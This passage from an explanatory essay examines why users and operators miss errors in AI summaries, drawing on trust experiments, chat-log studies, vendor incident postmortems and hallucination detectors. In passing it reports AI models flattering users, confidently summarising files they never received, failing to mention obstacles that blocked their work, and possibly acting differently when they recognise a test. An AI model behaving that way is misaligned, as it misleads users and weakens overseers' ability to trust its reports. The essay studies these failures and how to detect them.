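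Silent errors make p especially hard to estimate. If 5% of summaries contain a serious error, more than a third of readers will get 20 summaries in a row without one. If a reader notices only one in five errors, the tool will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. In the example above, that would raise the loss at which a check seems worthwhile from 86 minutes to 429. The reader would then check less often and notice even fewer errors, so the estimate could stay too low indefinitely.

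## Why readers keep trusting fluent text

Readers who miss most of a tool's errors will overestimate its reliability unless they notice some other sign of the problem, such as an incoherent argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people notice such signs. Participants received advice from an adviser, usually a chatbot, that was right every time, half the time or never. Only some of them learned afterwards which advice had been right.

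### Advice with and without feedback

Participants began by answering 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rating their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard, and students in the first experiment got only 49% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again.

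In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

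| Experiment | Fifth question | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | One the participant was unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | One the participant was unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | One the participant had right and was sure about | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | One the participant had right and was sure about | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

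People who got feedback learned, at least partly, to discount a bad adviser. When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance). People who read AI summaries usually get no feedback either, since nobody tells them afterwards which sentences were wrong.

In the third experiment, the 67% who followed the adviser with four confirmed successes gave up a correct answer to do so. The adviser was wrong on the fifth question whatever its record, and participants had started out 95% confident in the right answer. Among participants who received no feedback, only 38% followed an adviser with the same record. Each group had about 50 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that size. Feedback protects people from a tool that is usually wrong, but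 it seems to make them more willing to follow a good tool when it fails. A doctor who has checked 20 summaries and found them all sound may be more likely to accept the 21st when it is wrong.

Participants in the third experiment were more skeptical of false arguments than of true ones. During the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people whose adviser had argued for four falsehoods trusted it no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If readers of summaries behave the same way, a doctor who corrects one wrong line may keep trusting the rest of the text.

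Resisting a false argument also depended on already having a firm view. In the pooled data, participants who were 90% confident in their original answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so the one-point difference is probably closer to ordinary use. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

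Several features of the design probably made participants look more persuadable than they would be at work. They were not paid for accuracy and were not allowed to look anything up. The adviser was also told to change their minds, whereas nobody argues for an accidental error in a summary. On the other hand, participants had their own answers to compare with the advice and were warned that the adviser might be wrong. Someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar document has nothing to compare it with. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many readers would accept an error in a summary. The effect of feedback is more useful, and it appeared both between the first two experiments and within the third.

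### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 advised 140 people and other participants advised 123. Everyone who was advised also received feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Those figures include questions on which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. On the fifth question, where they always disagreed at first, the figures were about 71% and 48%. A good record helped the AI, which persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. It barely helped the human advisers, who persuaded 51% and 45% of people in the same conditions.

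This is weak evidence that people prefer machines to other people. The human advisers were strangers who had to defend a randomly assigned side on questions that many of them could not answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A human expert would have been a fairer comparison. In the experiment with physicians that Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about as much damage whether the physicians thought it came from an AI or from an expert. The quality of the argument may matter more than who people think wrote it.

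The third experiment supports the same conclusion. Instead of a conversation, half of its participants got a one-line message with the adviser's answer and no reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

### Length and explanations

Of the features of the conversations, flattery was most closely associated with persuasion. But GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Summaries rarely flatter their readers, so length and confident wording are more relevant to them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

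In one study, 301 people read questions that a language model had answered, along with the model's explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people and the model in how closely their confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. A hypothetical reader who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right, when the model was right 55% of the time, would be 25 points too confident and would not tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

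Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then varied the explanations' length and stated confidence, with three levels of each. People believed longer explanations more, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also responded to the stated confidence, so they miss a useful warning when a model's wording is confident but its internal confidence is low.

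The overestimate may be partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident from the start. The effect of length is more convincing because the researchers tested it by changing the explanations. All the models are now old, but this matters less because the finding is mainly about readers.

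Explanations can also persuade by appearing to set out the evidence. An early test of this is *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Its 80 participants judged whether claims were true, such as a claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some had no help, some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and some read an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. (Two other groups tried possible remedies.)

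| | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | Not compared here | 2.53 | 1.01 |

The explanations saved a minute and a half per claim without lowering overall accuracy, but when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help at all. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that they did not find the wrong ones odd. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the topic.

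ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time. If q is the share of explanations that are right, and people respond to right and wrong ones as they did here, the two kinds of help give

accuracy with explanations = 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q)

accuracy with passages = 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 0.70. At q = 0.95, which a current model might well reach on such claims, explanations would give about 84% and passages about 78%. A reader who wanted the most right answers in the least time would therefore choose the explanation and accept that they would usually miss its errors. This is reasonable for one person checking trivia, but less attractive for a hospital, where many doctors may rely on the same wrong summary and make the same mistake.

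### Leaving the source unopened

Readers could catch many errors by opening the source, but few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing data from 900 American adults, who made 68,879 Google searches. About 58% of the adults came across at least one AI summary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Pew* (2025) reports that people clicked on a website 8% of the time when the results page had a summary and 15% of the time when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time.

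Google called Pew's methodology flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Comparisons like Pew's are also weak because Google shows summaries mainly for certain kinds of search, such as questions, and people might click less on those anyway. The randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues describe avoids this problem and also found fewer clicks, so the summaries seem to cause some of the drop.

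A missing click is still ambiguous, because the reader may have trusted the summary, not cared enough to check it, or dismissed it and searched again. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) could better separate these possibilities in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* because they recorded both what people looked at and what they answered. They gave 917 people questions about short YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Everyone could watch the videos, and two groups could also ask an AI assistant that had access to them. One group's assistant gave helpful answers in the first two rounds, then plausible but wrong ones in the third, with no sign that anything had changed.

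People who skipped the relevant part of a long video and had no assistant got about 50% right. With a helpful assistant, people who skipped that part did almost as well as those who watched it. When the assistant turned deceptive, their accuracy fell to around 20%, while those who watched the relevant part scored only 5 to 9 points lower than the group without an assistant. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group, even among people who had relied on false answers.

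In the deceptive round, participants answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without watching the part that contained the answer. The short videos lasted less than a minute, so checking took little effort. However, participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy would improve if everyone watched. It was also a harsh test, since over 90% of the assistant's answers in the last round were wrong, while a real product's errors would be scattered among good answers.

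### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and taking its judgment as one's own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. Cognitive surrender is part of their broader theory, which adds AI as a third system of thinking alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation.

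The evidence comes from three experiments with 1,372 people and an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

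People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. People who trusted AI more, and those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of effortful thinking, were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

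"Surrender" may be too strong a word. The experiment mainly measured whether people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, which would happen if they accepted its answers unread, but also if they examined them carefully and missed the flaw. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, half of the conversations included probing questions from the participant, and many people still ended up with the wrong answer. Following the chatbot was not obviously a bad policy either. Accuracy rose 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell 15 when it was wrong, so access to it would improve accuracy overall if it were right more than about 38% of the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents AI as influencing today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. An experiment with trick questions and a chatbot on the same screen can't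 establish that.

In the third experiment, participants received a reward for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. Feedback had a large effect in the work of Jones and colleagues, and it probably did less here because this chatbot was wrong only some of the time. People can learn from feedback that a tool is useless, but not which of its next answers will be wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that was right half the time still persuaded 80% of people who knew its record. Most real products are right far more often than that, so experience with them should help even less in spotting a particular error.

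### What readers remember

Incorrect text might also change what its reader remembers. If it did, professionals who check AI drafts from memory, as the physicians at UC Davis did, would miss the errors because their memories would match the draft. Police officers could face the same problem, since police forces increasingly use AI to write incident reports, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*.

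So far, the evidence for an effect on memory is stronger for chatbots and pictures than for written summaries. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which some people talked to a chatbot that slipped in misinformation, and others read a misleading summary. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot formed the most false memories. Those who read the misleading summary formed slightly more than people who got honest information or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. The people who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their recollections, including the correct ones, so some of them may have sensed a conflict.

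For images, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025) reports a larger effect. Two hundred people looked at original pictures and later saw either the same pictures or versions altered by AI. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered pictures had about twice as many false recollections as the control group and were more confident in them. Neither result shows that a doctor who reads a summary with one wrong word will misremember the patient.

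### What people say and what they do

In surveys and ratings, people often express distrust of AI text. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* contrasts the majority of Americans who say they don't trust AI with an experiment from the University of California, San Diego, in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written one. This doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the AI. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* gives an example from the same research. A customer had praised a tablet, then complained about its storage, connection and battery, and finally returned it. The AI summary presented the complaints as minor drawbacks weighed against the tablet's strengths. A more favourable text would sell more tablets whoever wrote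 it. (The 60% hallucination rate in Live Science's headline has little to do with the summaries. According to ScienceBlog, it comes from questions about news that broke after the models' training data ended.)

Jones and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a gap between attitude and behaviour, because they measured both in the same people. Participants who had seen feedback on an adviser that was always wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still sided with it on the last question. In the second experiment, without feedback, people correctly said that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but followed all three equally often. Møller and colleagues cite a similar result from a representative American sample. People trusted AI search less than ordinary search, but links and citations raised their trust even when the citations were wrong or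 invented.

Readers can also distrust text because they believe AI was involved, whether or not it contains errors. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine learning expertise to rate research paper abstracts. People had written some of the abstracts, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model had written others from the full papers, and the same model had edited the rest. The readers could not reliably tell which were which, though they were confident that they could. They still generally rated abstracts as clearer and more credible when they thought a person had written them. Akpinar and colleagues also cite 13 experiments in which people lost trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed their use of AI.

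Suspicion of this kind gives little protection against a wrong summary, because a reader who marks down every text that seems machine-written will doubt the good ones as much as the bad ones and miss errors in AI text that looks human. Still, the ratings reflected something in the text itself and not only prejudice, since readers gave the lowest scores to the abstracts Llama had written alone and the highest to those it had edited.

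People can adapt their use of a tool when they see its errors plainly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.

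People bid less for the tool when it made more errors, but the drop was too small. Under the rules, the best bid was the chance of success multiplied by 50 cents. For someone who expected the tool to keep performing as it had in the demonstration, that was 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by six cents instead of 20. People also bid well below 45 cents after seeing only one error, which looks like too little trust. Some of this caution was sensible, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have written poor ones. The demonstration was also much more informative than ordinary use, because participants saw each result next to the sketch it was supposed to match, followed by a count of the errors.

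Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems less predictable. The bids did not differ significantly (23 cents against 25), but in a questionnaire, participants' expectations of AI's usefulness fell more after errors on easy tasks.

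## Why complaints and dashboards miss wrong answers

The people who bid on the diagram tool saw a count of its errors before bidding, but a company that runs an AI product rarely has such a count. It has to judge the answers from indirect signals, such as complaints, ratings, server records and the model's reports on its own work. All of these can stay steady or even improve while the answers get worse.

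### What users write in the chat

Potts and Sudhof used chat logs to measure how often users react when something goes wrong. The logs come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit chats, drew 100,000 English conversations at random from the rest, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 grade them.

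Opus found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of those, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed, because the user objected to one problem and missed another. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for complaints or frustration would catch only 12% of failures. Including the mixed conversations, which also contain a complaint, raises that to 21%. But a user who merely repeated a request also counted as reacting, and few such users would contact the company.

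The study sorts invisible failures into eight types, and the three most common each occurred in more conversations than visible failures did. In "the walkaway", the user leaves with the problem unsolved. In "the silent mismatch", the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. In "the confidence trap", the AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it, as when a doctor acts on a wrong chart summary.

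The grading took two stages. Three models first tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Opus then read only a short report of those tags and decided whether the conversation had failed and how. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels, compared with 86% when both models read the conversations. But two models that read the same short report are likely to agree more often, whether or not they are right. Agreement on the first-stage tags was much weaker. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for silent assumptions. The paper gives no such figure for agreement between the models and people.

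Walkaways are especially doubtful, because a user who leaves may have got what they wanted. When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether one was a walkaway.

The 79% figure also depends on the length of the chats. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so almost any failure would count as invisible. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible, which is a more useful figure because those users had a chance to object.

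To find out whether newer models fail less, Potts and Sudhof collected new answers to 2,000 of the single-message prompts from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers. The drop in the failure rate is better evidence, although Opus graded its own answers and those of similar models, and may have missed mistakes it would have made itself.

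The 41.7% also casts some doubt on the 63%. If single-message chats in the full sample failed at that rate, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed. A grader can probably find fault with almost any long conversation, but a measure that broad is a poor guide to how often the answers were wrong. One viral prompt may also have raised the figure. Potts and Sudhof (2026) found in a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, that a single template for the image generator Midjourney accounted for about a quarter of the chats they sampled from before October 2024. The models of the time mostly handled it badly.

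The follow-up is more useful for understanding who complains. It covers about 27,000 chats up to July 2025, and a model rated each user's skill at working with AI. The table leaves out the Midjourney chats and another unusual group. The figures in its last two rows are products of the study's own percentages.

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with a failure | 24% | 64% |
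| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| All chats with a visible sign of failure | 3% | 50% |
| All chats with only an invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

Judged by users' reactions, the product served its most skilled users far worse than its least skilled ones. Part of that difference is real, because skilled users set harder tasks, but the least skilled users were also more likely to leave with a failure they had not noticed. The result is partly circular, since questioning and refining the AI's answers counted as signs of skill. This hardly matters to an operator, because either way the complaints come mostly from people who check the answers.

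### From a thousand errors to eight reports

A frustrated message in a chat is still not a report, and errors drop out at each step on the way to one. Suppose that readers suspect 30% of errors, check 40% of those they suspect, find 70% of those they check and report 10% of those they find. Then 1,000 errors produce

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 8.4 reports

These percentages are invented, and an operator seldom knows the real ones, so it is hard to estimate the number of errors from the number of reports. If the four shares could be anywhere within 20–40%, 30–50%, 60–80% and 5–15%, eight reports could mean anywhere from about 330 to about 4,400 errors.

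The shares also change over time. After a few months without obvious trouble, readers might suspect only 15% of errors and check only 30% of those. The same 1,000 errors would then produce about three reports. Even if the number of errors doubled, the company would get about six reports, a quarter fewer than at the start. A manager looking at a chart of complaints would probably conclude that the tool had improved.

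With numbers this small, chance can hide a real change. If readers report independently and the company expects 8.4 reports a month, it will get 13 or more by chance in about one month in twelve. A 50% rise in errors would typically produce about 13 reports, so one month with that many would be only weak evidence that errors had risen.

Making reports easier to send helps only with the last step. If a one-click button raised the share of discovered errors that readers report from 10% to 50%, the company would get 42 reports. Even if readers reported every error they found, it would get only 84, because they never found the other 916.

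Those 84 are also a skewed sample of the thousand, with too many errors that look odd, such as a garbled name, and too few omissions. If a company builds its tests from user reports, the tests will have the same bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one test under hallucinations, and it covers performance in cases that users flagged. Such cases are valuable because they come from real use, but they can include only the kinds of error that somebody noticed.

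### Ratings

Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A rating takes less effort than a complaint, but it records how good the answer seemed to someone who may not have checked it.

Ratings can improve while accuracy falls. In a hypothetical example, an old version of a tool gets 5% of its answers wrong, and users notice half of the errors. A new version writes more smoothly and gets 8% wrong, but users notice only a quarter of the errors. If everyone who notices an error presses thumbs-down, the share of answers rated thumbs-down falls from 2.5% to 2%, even though errors are 60% more common. Users may also give more positive ratings because they like the smoother writing.

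In April 2025, user ratings helped mislead OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the last stage of training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

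Before release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. The users seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

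OpenAI had used ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a weak check on the training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not report a fall in accuracy, so the case is not direct evidence that ratings rise when facts get worse. The failure was also fairly noticeable. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. A version that got more dates wrong, in the same pleasant tone, could have stayed in use for much longer.

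OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful, since it usually means something went wrong. But treating the lack of one as a sign that the answer was right causes problems.

### Fast answers and successful requests

Servers produce records whether or not anyone complains, but Anthropic's quality problems in August and September 2025 are a good example of faults that response times and error counts are poorly suited to catch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped:

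- From August 5, the company's software sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, two days later, the bug affected 16%.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on one type of server sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code.
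- An update deployed in the same week exposed a fault in the software that ranks possible next words. It sometimes dropped the most probable word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Requests could still finish despite any of these bugs, so a count of failed requests would probably have shown nothing unusual. Unlike the other errors, the stray Thai characters can be caught by a simple program, and Anthropic has since added such a test.

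Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a traffic change that had seemed routine. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

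Anthropic's own tests also missed the decline. The company says the tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A rough calculation suggests the effect may have been small at first. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and the first bug spoils half of the answers it touches. If the bug affected 0.8% of requests, the score would fall by about 0.3 points, while chance could easily move it by a full point. If it affected 16%, the score would fall by about 6 points. That drop would be hard to miss, but it would appear only if the test questions passed through the same faulty routing as users' requests. Anthropic later said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

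A second incident, in spring 2026, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and this time a standard dashboard could have been misleading. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two of the three changes that caused the incident were meant to make the tool faster. On March 4, the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. In its tests, the change had made delays much shorter and results slightly worse on most tasks. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. During those five weeks, anyone who judged the product by its response times would have seen an improvement.

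The second change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and according to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different builds of the program from those the public had.

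The bug did leave an indirect trace. Each time it dropped the old reasoning, the servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept ready. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. System records can therefore help when a fault changes how much work the servers do.

The third change was an instruction to write less, including a 100-word limit on final answers unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no harm. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

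Users' reports were essential to finding the causes in both incidents. But many of those users were programmers, who can run code and see it fail. In the WildChat study, software development was the subject most closely associated with visible failures. InfoQ reports that one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, published her own audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Doctors who read chart summaries have no equivalent test, so a hospital should expect far less help from its users than Anthropic got.

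### Missing files and unreported obstacles

The model itself could warn users. If a contract fails to upload, the most useful reply is that no contract arrived. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes how the model can instead write a plausible summary from the request, the file name and its general knowledge of such documents. This can happen if the software passes on an empty or shortened document without an error message. The file may be a scan with no readable text, it may exceed the length limit, or a link may lead to a login page.

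The essay, which Hetzscholdt published but Claude wrote, gives figures from OpenAI's tests. When OpenAI removed the images from its prompts, its o3 model gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time. GPT-5, released later in 2025, did so 9% of the time. These figures are second-hand and the models are old, but they suggest that training can greatly reduce the problem. If 1% of 100,000 uploads failed without warning, a model with o3's rate would invent an answer for about 870 users, and one with GPT-5's rate would do so for 90. Few of these users would have reason to suspect it, since they know they attached a file.

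Models give such answers partly because common scoring methods reward guessing. The essay compares two small OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. User ratings may create the same incentive in a finished product. A user who is told that the file is unreadable may well press thumbs-down, while one who gets an invented summary may be satisfied.

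Operators don't have to depend on the model for the simplest cases. The upload software can stop if it extracts no text. It can also warn the user when a document is too long to fit, which would have helped the San Diego physician whose summary covered only two notes.

A program can't anticipate every obstacle, especially when a model works alone on a long task and then reports what it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Operators who use the models in their own products may have to write and test similar instructions.

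*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's report also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If the model is more careful in tests than in ordinary work, it may fail to mention obstacles more often in real use than OpenAI measured.

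## Automatic checks on live output

Operators who can't count on users to report errors can have a program compare each output with its source. Most such programs follow the same four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Test whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision about the whole text.

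Suppose the San Diego chart summary had contained the sentence "Moderate aortic stenosis, seen by cardiology in May". The program would split it into two claims, retrieve the cardiology note and check both claims against it. If the note had "severe" instead of "moderate" and a date in May, the claim about severity would fail and the claim about the cardiology visit would pass.

Each step can add mistakes. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, points out that the way a program splits text into claims determines which statements get checked and the total used to calculate the error rate. If a paragraph contains one false claim, its error rate is 10% when the program splits it into ten claims and 5% when it splits it into twenty.

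Agnoli and colleagues checked Google's health overviews with HallOumi without first searching for relevant passages. Their software went through the full text of every page cited for a statement in overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens, and accepted a sentence if any one window supported it. A sentence that combined facts from distant parts of a page could therefore fail because no single window contained them all. A long page also gives a false sentence more chances to pass. If each window had an independent 1% chance of wrongly supporting the sentence, it would pass about 18% of the time on a page with 20 windows. The last step was also lenient, because one true sentence in a paragraph could offset a false one.

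Some checkers judge the whole text at once instead of splitting it into claims. Tamber and colleagues tried both methods on four sets of summaries that people had labeled. Several small detectors did better claim by claim, while GPT-4o did better with the whole summary, though its instructions also differed between the two methods. Judging the whole text takes less computation, but it doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

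### Small classifiers

The cheapest way to test a claim is with an entailment classifier, a small model that takes a passage and a claim and returns the probability that the passage supports the claim. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, is one. Its open version has 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), a tiny fraction of what a large language model has. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes another, with 770 million parameters, which learned from factual errors that GPT-4 had made up for the purpose. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of existing tests at a four-hundredth of the cost. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found a similar result on about 3,000 claims from biographies, where MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%. (Calling every claim true would have scored 57.4%.)

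HallOumi is larger, with 8 billion parameters, but Agnoli and colleagues still ran it on a single consumer graphics card, which took about a week. Two human coders then judged 100 statements between them, and HallOumi's verdicts matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi rejected a statement that the coder considered supported. The coders judged different statements, so the test doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

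Detectors did far worse on FaithBench, the set of difficult summaries described earlier. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, on which a coin flip scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best with 57.7%, the MiniCheck versions scored between 50.5% and 55%, and the open HHEM scored 51.4%. These figures understate what detectors can do on ordinary summaries. When Tamber and colleagues left out the borderline summaries, the best model given no human-marked examples scored 68.8%. Across their four datasets, no method averaged more than 78%.

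A detector's score on one test is a poor guide to how it will do on another. Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector that does well on artificial errors may do less well on errors models make naturally. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on the output of two small models of the kind that run on a phone or laptop, and the ranking for one was close to the reverse of that for the other. A simple comparison of words did about as well as much more elaborate checks. Operators therefore need to test a detector on their own product's output, with people marking a sample, before relying on it.

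Claim-scoring systems apply the four steps to long texts. FActScore breaks a biography into atomic facts, checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the reference supports. VeriFact does much the same for medical text, with the patient's record as the reference. Either a small classifier or a large language model can test the claims. The computation can add up quickly because a single sentence may contain many claims, each of which needs its own search and test.

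### AI judges

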